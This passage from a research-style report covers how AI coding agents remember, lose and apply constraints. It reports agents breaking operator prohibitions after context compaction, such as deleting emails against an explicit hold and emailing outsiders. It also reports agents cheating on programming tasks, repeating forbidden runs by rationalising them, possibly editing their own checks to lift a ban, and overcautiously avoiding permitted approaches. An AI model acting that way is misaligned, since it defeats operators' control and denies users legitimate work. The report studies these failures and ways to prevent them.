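Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with 300 questions. Each case had six memories, one new fact and a chain of dependencies like the one above. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered the questions and judged the answers. With PACMI, 99 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 90 percent for a version of A-MEM, a system that links related memories without tracking whether they are still valid. The whole difference came from questions with a false premise, where PACMI scored 97 percent and the A-MEM version scored 71 percent.

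Most of that advantage came from a separate step that compares each question with the outdated memories before answering. Without it, PACMI got 50 of the 100 false-premise questions wrong instead of 3. When PACMI did not withdraw dependent memories, total errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). With only six memories per case, the model usually saw the new fact anyway. Withdrawal may matter more in a large store, where the new fact and the old conclusion might never appear together, but the study did not test one.

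The researchers also supplied the dependency links themselves and did not give them to the rival systems. An agent that has to infer the links from its notes will miss some. A team can supply the most important ones by hand in the "Reopen if" line of a decision record, which already names the fact the decision depends on.

The clearest evidence against overwriting comes from a rival system that had an LLM rewrite old memories to match new facts. It answered only 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, while the other systems scored at least 95 percent. If the company returned to its old hosting plan, a rewritten memory that "Redis is safe for the queue" would hide the March failure. Among other systems, Malo and Qiu mention TOKI, which keeps the losing fact in an audit entry when two facts conflict, and MemTX, which repairs derived records after a retraction.

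### Expiry, replacement and checking at use

An expiry date is the simplest remedy because nobody has to notice that anything changed. But like the timed bans in tabu search, it is not tied to the reason for the record. A 28-day limit would remove the Redis warning months before the hosting plan changed.

A superseding record, such as record 19, is more precise because it includes what changed. But someone has to write it, and the person who changes the hosting plan may not know about record 12. The results from STALE suggest that an agent handling the change could also miss its connection to record 12.

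Even after someone writes the new record, old copies may remain elsewhere. In Nakayashiki's scenarios, the correction was already in the archive, but agents went wrong because the one-line memory they saw had not changed. Provenance links would let a program find every memory that came from a record and add a warning to each when the record is marked "superseded". The agent would then see the problem without having to check the archive.

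Checking a reason when it is used also works when nobody noticed the change. For example, an agent looks up the current hosting plan before it rejects Redis. This takes time in every session that relies on the record, and it depends on the agent choosing to check, which Nakayashiki's agents mostly did not do for bans. The agent must also be able to look up whether the reason still holds.

These methods solve different problems, and a team can combine them. Checking a record when an agent uses it works well if the record has a clear condition, and a superseding record saves later agents from repeating the investigation. Expiry is best for records with no known cause, and even then a review date is safer than automatic deletion.

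### GitHub Copilot's memory

GitHub combines checking and expiry in the memory of its coding assistant, Copilot. In a post about the design, GitHub explains that it considered a separate service to resolve conflicts and remove old memories, but chose to have agents check memories when they use them because that was simpler and cheaper.

When an agent finds something that could help with later tasks, it stores a fact, a reason and citations to lines of code. In GitHub's example, the fact is that a version number must match in three places, and the citations give the file and line for each. A new session loads the repository's most recent memories, and the agent is instructed to check a memory's citations before using it. If the code contradicts the memory or a cited location does not exist, the agent is encouraged to store a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent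 can store it again to renew its date.

In January, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's memories would expire after 28 days, but its documentation limits deletion to memories that go unused for 28 days. That period may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses a memory. The feature is still in public preview, so the rules may change again.

Copilot also stores users' personal preferences, sometimes citing a quotation from the user. It can't check these preferences against code, so it uses its own judgment about whether they still apply. The quotation helps keep a remark such as "I don't like the dark sidebar" from turning into a broader ban.

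Repository owners can also review and delete stored facts. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a repository-wide switch that stops Copilot from reading or storing facts about the repository but does not delete existing ones.

GitHub tested the checks by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it doesn't say how many cases it tested or which model it used. A false memory with a broken citation is fairly easy to catch. The test did not include a memory whose cited code was intact but whose reason no longer held.

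In trials with real developers, people merged 90 percent of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83 percent when it did not. Positive feedback on Copilot's code review comments rose from 75 to 77 percent with memory. GitHub reports that both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The coding agent's gain is substantial, but it comes from comparing memories of every kind with no memory at all. It does not show how much the citation checks or the expiry rule contributed, or whether agents repeated fewer failures.

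GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) overstates the checks when it says they ensure that stale context is "never used". The agent checks because its instructions tell it to, and it can skip them. More importantly, some reasons that can go out of date are not in the code.

### What to cite when the code is gone

Copilot's rules suit facts about existing code. A rejected approach is usually no longer in the code, so checking against the current files can give the wrong answer. For example, according to the documentation, Copilot can learn facts from pull requests closed without merging, but those facts affect its behaviour only if the current code still supports them. This keeps an abandoned convention from spreading. It would also filter out the lesson from a failed attempt to use Redis in a closed pull request, because the current code would contain no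 evidence of the failure.

The 28-day rule has a similar drawback. It lets a rarely used warning expire but keeps a naming convention that agents apply every day, even though the warning can be worth more. An agent needs the Redis record, for example, only when someone thinks of moving the queue, which may happen twice a year.

The table shows what would happen if an agent checked different possible citations for the memory "Do not run the job queue in Redis" under each hosting plan.

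| What the memory cites | Old plan: the warning is valid | New plan: the warning is stale |
|---|---|---|
| The deleted Redis code | Not found, so the agent may drop a valid warning | Not found |
| The current PostgreSQL code | Found, so the warning stays | Found, so the stale warning stays |
| The commit that removed Redis | Found, so the warning stays | Found, so the stale warning stays |
| The setting that names the hosting plan | Unchanged, so the warning stays | Changed, so the agent looks again |
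| A test that restarts Redis with jobs waiting | Jobs disappear, which confirms the warning | Jobs survive, which contradicts it |

The commit is good evidence that the failure happened, but it cannot show that the reason no longer holds, because a commit does not change. The setting and the test can show this, so a record of a failed approach needs to cite both the evidence of the failure and the condition that keeps it relevant. For the job queue, these would be the revert commit and the configuration file line that names the hosting plan. If the plan is not in the repository, the record can cite the provider's documentation or name the person who manages the account.

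A test gives the most direct answer, but it needs a safe place to run and someone to maintain it. It suits a failure that takes minutes to reproduce. Only a full training run can test Amazon's note about 100 epochs, so citing the version of the model's architecture would be more practical. If the version had not changed, the agent would have no grounds to argue that the context was different, though a new version would not prove that 100 epochs had become safe.

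*EA-Graph* (2026) describes a stricter way to use such citations. The system ties each stored claim to the content used to verify it. When that content changes, the system withdraws the claim instead of leaving the agent to judge it, so the agent can't see a stale claim and trust it anyway. Complete withdrawal works less well for failures, because an agent that no longer sees the Redis record has no reason to test the new plan before moving the queue. It would be better to keep showing the failure with a note that the hosting plan has changed and that nobody has tested Redis since.

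A memory that records an order should cite the order itself. For the ban that the head of operations issued on 5 March, the agent should check whether the head of operations has withdrawn it. The ban stays in force even if a configuration file changes or a 28-day timer expires.

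## Why agents break prohibitions they have been given

Some agents obey a ban long after its reason has gone, and some break a ban that is still in force. Suppose the head of operations has ordered the team to keep the job queue in PostgreSQL. An agent receives that order at the start of a session, and some hours later it moves the queue to Redis. There are three possible causes:

- The order is no longer in the context window, usually because compaction removed it.
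- The order is still there, but it influences the agent less than it did at the start.
- The order is there, but something else in the context outweighs it, such as existing code that does the opposite.

Each cause needs a different remedy, and a team can usually find out which one applies. If the text the model received just before the violation does not contain the prohibition, the prohibition was lost before that point. Otherwise, the team can give the same request and files to a new session with the prohibition at the top. If the agent now obeys, the length of the earlier session was probably the cause. If it still disobeys, the request or the files are more likely to be the cause.

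### When compaction removes the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction affects agents' compliance with rules they otherwise obey. Early in each test session, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then works through ordinary tasks until it receives a request that conflicts with the rule. A program checks the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address, so no model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

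None of the seven models broke a rule in 189 runs with the full history in context. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30 percent of another 189 runs. The rate was 59 percent for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 30 percent for Qwen3.6-27B, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4 percent for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. All seven are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

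Agents broke the rule only when the summary omitted it. They did so in 38 percent of 315 such runs, compared with none of the 90 runs where the summary kept the rule. Some of these runs contained material meant to make the omission more likely, so they don't show how often ordinary compaction drops a rule. A more controlled test used summaries that differed only in whether they included the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs without it and in none with it.

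Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, which models often respect without being told. An instruction to keep a job queue in PostgreSQL is a company rule, and no model would refuse to use Redis unless instructed to.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, agents using three different models broke company rules in 7 to 13 percent of runs. With summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, the same agents broke them in 33 to 93 percent. GLM-5.1 was safe only with its own summaries. With the summariser from LangMem, a published toolkit for agent memory, it broke the rule in 70 percent of 20 runs.

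Real coding sessions show the same pattern. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) collected 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 sessions. The summaries that followed left out 6.2 percent of the feature requests but 36.8 percent of the prohibitions. An agent can often recover a missing feature request from the code it has already written, but a prohibition leaves nothing in the files to recover it from.

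Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary builds on the one before. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary was missing 0.9 rules and the tenth was missing 1.9, although the summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. Lost rules do not explain every violation, because the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in context.

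### Putting the rule back

The simplest protection is to put the rule outside the history that gets compacted. Chen gave three models the same company rules in different places and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when it was in the system message, the block of standing instructions that the agent program sends with every request. Claude Code reloads most startup material from disk after compaction, so an instruction file there offers similar protection.

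Where that isn't possible, the agent program can store the rule separately and re-insert its exact words after every compaction. In Chen's test, this took about 47 tokens each time and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. It still worked when the relevant rule was among 15 unrelated ones. It also didn't make agents too cautious, as they completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as purchases below the spending limit, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the ordinary history.

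*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to pick out the rules to re-insert. The model reads only the user's messages and copies any rule into a list. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the rules in three kinds of long session, while ordinary summaries by older open models kept 1 to 12 percent. The list must also record when a rule is withdrawn, or the program will keep re-inserting an order that the head of operations has cancelled.

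Re-inserting a prohibition does not always restore full compliance. In another test by Wang and colleagues, an agent using gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) where the instruction survived.

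Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one published session, the summary had lost the instruction and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may explain why the number did not reach zero. A restored instruction about the job queue could fail in the same way if the summary gives the next step as "finish moving the queue to Redis". The model tested is much weaker than those in current coding agents, so the exact numbers matter less than this mechanism.

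### Do prohibitions fade in a long session?

A rule might also lose influence while its full text is still in the context window. Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that this happens to prohibitions but not to requirements. Agents using 12 models investigated a simulated server fault in 4,416 trials. In the second exchange, each agent read a policy file with eight rules about how to write its replies. After 5 to 25 exchanges, it had to write a detailed report, and a program checked the report against every rule.

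According to the paper's summary, Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent after 5 exchanges to 33 percent after 16, while compliance with requirements held at 100 percent. But the prohibition figures come from one rule, the ban on bullet points. Averaged over all five prohibitions, compliance fell only from 95 to 80 percent.

Gamage recorded results for each rule for four models. The table shows the share of reports that followed each rule after 5 exchanges and after 25.

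| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bullet points | 73 → 20% | 77 → 63% | 60 → 10% | 100 → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 93% | 100 → 100% |
| No headings | 100 → 87% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| No first person | 100 → 97% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 93% | 100 → 100% |
| No use of "however" | 100 → 100% | 100 → 97% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
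| End with a set tag | 100 → 100% | 43 → 87% | 47 → 33% | 100 → 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100% | 57 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100% | 37 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |

Bullet points account for nearly three-fifths of the total decline in compliance with the five prohibitions, and code blocks in Mistral's reports account for most of the rest. Compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87 percent or above. Compliance with the three requirements also varied. Qwen left out the closing tag in about half of its reports from the start, while Nemotron followed all three requirements better in longer sessions. Gemma followed all the prohibitions and requirements.

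For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule, so we can't tell whether the agents broke prohibitions or requirements. The share of reports that broke a rule rose with session length for several of these models, including Llama 3.3 70B, where it went from 3 to 47 percent. GPT-4o broke at least one rule in every report after only 5 exchanges, so its failures can't be due to a long session.

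The decline may also occur because the model copies its own earlier style. Once an agent has used bullet points in one reply, that reply stays in its context. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from fading. The results support the narrower claim that some models get worse at suppressing certain habits over a long session.

A second study, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), found little general decline in rule-following over the course of a conversation. It tested seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on many kinds of rules. The models both answered the request and followed the rule in 90.9 percent of replies at the third exchange and 90.0 percent at the twelfth. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for more than half of the failures.

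Zhu and Yuan also asked each model to state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation. In 89 percent of the failures, the model could state the rule it had broken. This confirms that a model can fail to apply a rule in its context, so an agent's ability to quote the head of operations' order is weak evidence that it will obey.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) offers a possible reason why bullet points were so much harder to suppress than the word "however". It studied short prompts that forbid a single word, such as a request for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The instruction made the forbidden word less likely when models obeyed, but had much less effect or none when they failed. If the same holds for design choices, an instruction not to use Redis will be hardest to follow when Redis would be the model's first suggestion, as it might be for "speed up the job queue".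 It may help to say what the agent should do instead, for example "Keep the job queue in PostgreSQL and look for slow queries."

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten exchanges, depending on the model, but did not test whether this works. Chen's results don't settle the question, because compaction had removed the rule altogether in that study. Repetition is easy enough to try, but it may not prevent this kind of failure.

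### When existing code points the other way

Coding agents learn a project's conventions from its files, which can contradict a rule the agent has been given. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol). Agents had to add a feature that looks up one task in a small task-management application. The feature involved six design choices, each with two options that passed the same tests, such as returning a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1".

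When there was no similar code to copy, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice and took it in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing files used the opposite option, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs. The location of the code mattered more than the amount. When three files that also dealt with tasks used a pattern, agents copied it in 347 of 360 runs. They copied the pattern in only 13 of 360 runs when it appeared in three files that dealt with projects and the task files did the opposite.

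The researchers then asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol for an option that none of the existing files used. They tested two of the six choices.

| Guidance in the task | Runs that passed the tests and used the requested option |
|---|---:|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| A written rule and a code example | 60 of 60 |

A written rule also worked in 60 of 60 runs when it was in the instruction file instead of the task. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 of 120. So agents can follow a clear rule even when every relevant file in the existing code contradicts it.

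The rules in this study had two advantages over a typical ban: they were worded as positive instructions, and they included a statement that they took precedence over the existing code. Zhu and colleagues did not test a rule without that statement, so the results don't show how well a bare "Do not use Redis" would work.

This matters when a rejected approach has left traces in the code. Suppose the team moved receipts back to PostgreSQL, but the thumbnail code in the same folder still puts its jobs in Redis. An agent asked to add a job for monthly invoices may copy the thumbnail code, because nothing marks it as a leftover. Real projects contain such leftovers too, like the banned interface library that Ghimire and Damian found still in use.

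The best remedy is to delete the leftovers, starting with those closest to where agents will work. Until then, the instruction file can name them:

> Store all new jobs in PostgreSQL. This takes precedence over existing code. The file app/jobs/thumbnails.py still uses Redis and is due for removal, so do not copy it.

Existing code can also reinforce a ban. If every job in the folder uses PostgreSQL, an agent that adds another will probably use it too without being told. The ban matters most when someone asks the agent to change the queue itself, because that task gives the agent a reason to depart from the existing code.

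An agent can also follow its own reasoning over a rule, as Amazon's agent did when it kept trying 100 epochs. Clearer wording might have helped, but a program that rejected 100-epoch runs would have prevented the repeats regardless of what the agent concluded.

### Turning a prohibition into a check

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks:

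1. The system splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", it applies only to backend tests.
2. GPT-5.2 rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own, then sorts it by what it restricts.
3. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 writes a check for the rule and tries it out on the project.
4. The checks run while the agent works. If the agent breaks a rule, it gets an error message that names the rule, and it can correct the mistake.

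A program can test three kinds of rules: which commands an agent may run, which patterns may appear in the code, and which parts of the software may use which others. To block a command such as "npm run compile", ContextCov puts a small program of the same name in front of the real one. The substitute receives the agent's command first and either refuses it or passes it on.

Other rules need an LLM's judgement. The instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids one component from using another's storage keys merely to change that other component. A program can find the storage keys in a file, but it can't easily determine which component they belong to or why the code uses them. ContextCov gives such rules to an LLM along with the changed code, and treats the answer as a warning instead of blocking the change. 93 of the 788 checks it created for 12 Python projects were of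 this kind.

Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 300 programming tasks from those projects. The projects' old versions had no instruction files, so an LLM wrote them from the existing documentation and settings. In one comparison group, the agent had only the instruction file. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the agent's work, and the agent could revise it up to five times, the same limit as with the automatic checks.

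| Method | Final code with no detected violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Review by Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased towards the automatic checks, because the same checks told the agent what to fix and then scored the result. When Opus 4.5 reviewed the final code, it found no violations in 30 percent of cases with the checks and 29 percent with the instruction file alone. Human reviewers also judged that about one in six of the violations the checks reported in existing code was not real.

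The increase in solved tasks is more convincing because it comes from the benchmark's own tests, and the group with the LLM reviewer had as many chances to revise but showed no gain. But the increase is small, and the study covers rules of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the checks helped with prohibitions specifically.

### A check for the job queue

The Python program below enforces part of the head of operations' order by listing every file in the background-jobs folder that loads a Redis library.

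```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

BANNED = {"redis", "rq"}  # rq runs job queues on Redis

def loads_redis(file):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            names = [item.name for item in node.names]
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            names = [node.module or ""]
        else:
            continue
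        if any(name.split(".")[0] in BANNED for name in names):
            return True
    return False

def check(folder="app/jobs"):
    return [str(f) for f in Path(folder).rglob("*.py") if loads_redis(f)]
```

If the list contains any files, the team's server rejects the change with a message such as "The job queue must stay in PostgreSQL. Head of operations, 5 March 2026." The leftover thumbnail code would trigger the check immediately, so the team has to remove that code first or apply the check only to changed files.

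The check covers less than the order does. It would miss a move to another queue system, such as RabbitMQ, or a file elsewhere in the application that connects to Redis for the queue. It could also reject a harmless change, such as a job that clears old pages from a Redis cache.

A small edit can make the ban far too broad. If someone replaces "app/jobs" with "app", the program enforces "never use Redis" throughout the application and blocks the page cache as well as the job queue. An agent that read the written instruction could see that it concerns the job queue, but the program only compares names.

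ContextCov makes this mistake more likely because it interprets unclear rules strictly. It turns "Use pnpm" into a block on three other package managers everywhere in the project, even if the author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that wrongly blocked changes push people to write clearer rules. That works if a person sees the error message, but an agent working alone might build a worse cache without Redis.

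The check also keeps enforcing the ban after the head of operations withdraws the order in July. An agent that starts to carry out decision record 19 gets the same rejection as in March, because nothing in the program refers to the hosting plan or to the status of the order.

To prevent this, the team can keep the order in a file with a status line and have the check read that line first:

```python
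def check(folder="app/jobs"):
    order = Path("orders/job-queue.md").read_text()
    if "Status: in force" not in order:
        return []
    return [str(f) for f in Path(folder).rglob("*.py") if loads_redis(f)]
```

When the head of operations changes the status to "withdrawn", the check stops blocking Redis. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a similar ledger that pairs every rule with a check and keeps withdrawn rules on file, marked as no longer binding. Changes to the order or the check should need the head of operations' approval, because otherwise an agent could lift the ban by editing one line.

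A failure report needs a different check, one that tests the result instead of banning the method. The team could use a test that restarts the queue with jobs waiting, on the same hosting plan as the live application. Nobody would then have to remember to lift a ban when the plan changes, and the test would also catch any other data store that loses jobs at a restart. But it can't enforce the head of operations' order, because a Redis queue that kept every job would pass even while the order was in force.

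## How to test whether remembered constraints are respected

The check on the jobs folder covers one change at a time. To find out whether its memory store works, a team has to run agents with and without the records and compare their choices. An agent that has the Redis record and leaves the queue in PostgreSQL might have done the same without the record. It might also have started to avoid Redis everywhere, not just for the queue.

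### Two errors to count

An agent can go wrong in two ways with a record of a rejected approach:

- A repeat: the record applies, but the agent chooses the rejected approach anyway. For example, it moves the queue to Redis on the old hosting plan.
- A needless avoidance: the record does not apply, but it puts the agent off a good approach. For example, the agent refuses to use Redis for a page cache, or for the queue after the company has changed its hosting plan.

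If a tester counts only how often an agent repeats rejected approaches, an agent that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, demonstrated this with two scripted agents in simulated office work, where facts and permissions change after the agent plans its actions. The agent that always declined never took a forbidden action, but it handled none of the 30 scenarios correctly. The agent that always went ahead proposed something forbidden in all 30. Abouzahra therefore scores missed suspensions and unnecessary suspensions separately. Chen's compaction study similarly checked that agents still made permitted purchases.

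Language models make both errors. In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,500 questions about health, coding and general matters, along with memories that deserved different amounts of influence on the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, gave at least one memory too much influence in 53 percent of its replies and at least one too little in 36 percent. Two common training methods reduced one error but increased the other. The memories were of every kind, and the models answered without extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to failure records or coding agents. The trade-off is still a good reason to report both errors.

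### Four conditions

A test needs four conditions to measure both errors:

1. No record. The agent has to speed up the job queue and knows nothing about the failed move to Redis.
2. A record that applies. The task and the hosting plan are the same, and the memory store contains the Redis failure.
3. A record out of scope. The store contains the same failure, but the task is to build a page cache.
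4. A record whose reason has been withdrawn. The agent has to speed up the queue, and the company has moved to the new hosting plan.

Only the record should change within each comparison. Wang did this in the retry experiment by changing only the memory block in the prompt. But even an irrelevant record can affect the result. In *SWE-Bench-CL*, Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025) found that models' solutions changed considerably when an unrelated programming issue and its fix came before the task. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs, but a careful tester would still give the agents without the record an unrelated note of the same length.

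Every condition also needs a task on which the agent would choose the rejected approach if it had no record. If an agent without the record chose Redis in only 3 of 100 runs, it would avoid Redis in the other 97 even if the memory system never showed it the record. Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues (2025), in *From Tools to Teammates*, checked for this problem when they tested coding rules such as starting every function name with "g_". Without the rules, the model Command R+ produced code that matched them less than 1 percent of the time, so compliance was almost certainly due to the rules.

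Such tasks are harder to find with stronger models. A model that looks up the hosting plan unprompted will avoid Redis even without a record, so the tester needs a failure whose cause the agent can't find in the files.

The page cache needs its own runs without a record because it is a different task. Suppose an agent with the record chooses Redis for the cache in 30 of 100 runs. The record has done a lot of damage if the agent would have chosen Redis 80 times without it, but has made almost no difference if the agent would have chosen Redis 32 times. The runs on the queue can't show which is true. The new hosting plan also needs its own runs without a record, because an agent that reads the plan's documentation may favour Redis more than before.

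Redis must also be clearly the better choice in the last two conditions, or avoiding it would not be an error. For the queue, the task description could include that receipts arrive late and that speed now matters more than having few systems. An agent that first tests Redis on a separate server should count as having chosen it, because testing is the sensible response when the reason for rejecting Redis has been withdrawn.

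In the fourth condition, the agent should reconsider Redis if the stored record is a failure report, but not if it is an order that is still in force, so the record must make clear which it is.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Each is the number of runs out of 100 in which the agent chose Redis, assuming that agents without the record choose it equally often in all three situations.

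| Task | Without the record | With the record | Right choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Queue, old hosting plan | 80 | 10 | PostgreSQL |
| Page cache | 80 | 30 | Redis |
| Queue, new hosting plan | 80 | 20 | Redis |

The repeat rate is 10/100, or 10 percent. With the record, the agent avoided Redis in 70 cache runs and in 80 runs on the new plan, so the rate of needless avoidance is 150/200, or 75 percent.

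Agents without the record also avoided Redis in 20 of every 100 runs, so the record caused only part of that avoidance. It reduced Redis use by 50 percentage points on the cache and 60 on the new plan. That is 62.5 percent of the cache runs that would otherwise have used Redis, and 75 percent of those on the new plan.

Judged by repeats alone, the record looks excellent, since it cut them from 80 percent to 10. The comparison changes when both errors count:

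| System | Repeats | Needless avoidance |
|---|---:|---:|
| No record | 80% | 20% |
| The record | 10% | 75% |
| A ban on Redis everywhere | 0% | 100% |

Which system is best depends on how often the record applies and what each error costs. Suppose a repeat takes 20 hours to repair and a needless avoidance gives up a saving of 40 hours. If the record applies to a share a of later tasks, it does more good than harm when

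> 20 × (0.80 − 0.10) × a > 40 × (0.75 − 0.20) × (1 − a)

This simplifies to 14a > 22(1 − a), so a has to be above 0.61. If the record applies to fewer than about six in ten of the tasks where it comes up, the team would be better off without it. Adding the scope and a "Reopen if" line might reduce needless avoidance without bringing back the repeats, and the team can check this by rerunning the same test.

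### How far to trust the rates

Ten repeats in 100 runs do not mean that the true rate is exactly 10 percent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a plausible range for a proportion:

> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the formula gives (0.1192 ± 0.0619) / 1.0384, or 5.5 to 17.4 percent.

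Smaller tests leave much more doubt. An agent that never repeats the failure in 20 runs could still have a true repeat rate of 16 percent. One hundred runs per cell are plenty for large effects like the example's 50-point loss on the page cache, which has an interval of about 37 to 60 points. But they are too few to tell whether a new wording has halved the repeat rate from 10 to 5 percent. The tester would need about 435 runs with each wording for an 80 percent chance of detecting that change.

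The interval covers only the variation between runs of the same task. Ten tasks with ten runs each are more useful for learning about failure records in general than one task with 100 runs, but the calculation then has to account for how similar the results from the same task tend to be.

A program can score most runs by checking whether the finished code stores jobs in Redis. Written plans need a judge, who should not know which condition a plan came from. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) has a good procedure for this, in which the criterion was fixed before the first of 320 runs and Claude Opus then judged the replies in shuffled order without seeing the condition, the task or the code changes.

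### Finding the stage that failed

A record can help only if somebody writes it correctly, the system retrieves it, and the agent applies it. Error rates alone do not show which stage failed. Chandran and colleagues suggest that the repeated failures at Amazon happened because the context window could not hold the full history, no memory of failures lasted from one run to the next, and the agent tended to rationalise. A better memory store would fix the lack of lasting memory but might not reduce the rationalising.

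A tester can use three versions of the test to work out whether an agent fails at recording, retrieving or applying a constraint. In the first, the agent works through the earlier sessions, writes its own notes and has to find them again. In the second, the tester replaces those notes with correct ones, so only retrieval and application can fail. In the third, the tester puts the correct record directly into the context window, so only application can fail.

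The table continues the invented example and again shows how many runs out of 100 chose Redis. On the new plan, the correct records include a record that the old failure no longer applies.

| What the tester supplies | Queue, old plan | Page cache | Queue, new plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct records in the memory store | 8 | 65 | 25 |
| Correct records in the context window | 5 | 65 | 70 |

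The agent used Redis for the page cache in 80 runs without a record, 30 with its own notes, and 65 with correct notes. Most of the drop therefore came from how the agent wrote its notes, which had probably left out that the failure concerned the job queue. Skipping the search made no further difference. The remaining gap of 15 runs arose because the agent applied a correct record too broadly.

On the new plan, retrieval was the main problem. Correct notes hardly helped until the tester gave them directly to the agent, perhaps because the search kept returning the March failure instead of the newer record. The differences on the old plan are small enough to be due to chance.

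*The Memory Trap* (2026) more formally defines the distinction between writing a note and applying it. Overgeneralisation happens at writing when a note's stated scope is wider than the experience behind it supports, and at reading when an agent applies the note outside that stated scope. A raw trajectory records the experience itself, so it can't overstate the scope. If an agent reads the raw log of the Redis failure and still refuses to build a Redis cache, the error happened at reading.

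*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) describes a case in which agents' notes on their failures were too poor for better retrieval to help. Agents got stuck in a bolt-unscrewing puzzle, restarted it, and tried again under different memory conditions. In a follow-up with 54 retries, 43 (80 percent) ended in the same dead end as before. The agents had written 24 structured notes on their failures in the original experiment. In all 24, they blamed faulty execution or observation, such as a missing screenshot. In 15, they advised continuing with or retesting the failed plan, and they never proposed a different one.

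### Sorting errors by inspection

*MemFail*, from May 2026, locates errors by inspecting the memory store instead of replacing its contents. For each memory needed to answer a question, GPT-5 mini makes up to four checks in order:

1. Is there any trace of the information in the store? If not, this is a storage error.
2. Does the stored version keep the critical details? If not, this is a summary error.
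3. Did the search return it? If not, this is a retrieval error.
4. Did the model use it to answer correctly? If not, this is a reasoning error.

The benchmark covers four memory systems: Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. Its most relevant questions concern facts that hold only under a condition. Storage and summary errors both occur in the writing stage. In one summary error, the store kept a character's habit of building clockwork automatons but lost the condition that he built them only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10.

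When a condition was spread over several sentences, all four systems failed mainly through summary errors. Questions that needed several separate facts mostly led to retrieval errors, and Mem0 often failed to store details from long texts. Reasoning errors were rare. People checked 364 of GPT-5 mini's classifications and agreed with 358. In that sample, they counted 106 retrieval errors, 56 storage errors, 52 summary errors and no reasoning errors.

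Storing whole conversations word for word rules out storage and summary errors. This method did relatively well on conditional facts but worse when the answer depended on several scattered facts. Using a stronger model inside the memory system did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them, although the models compared were mostly small ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

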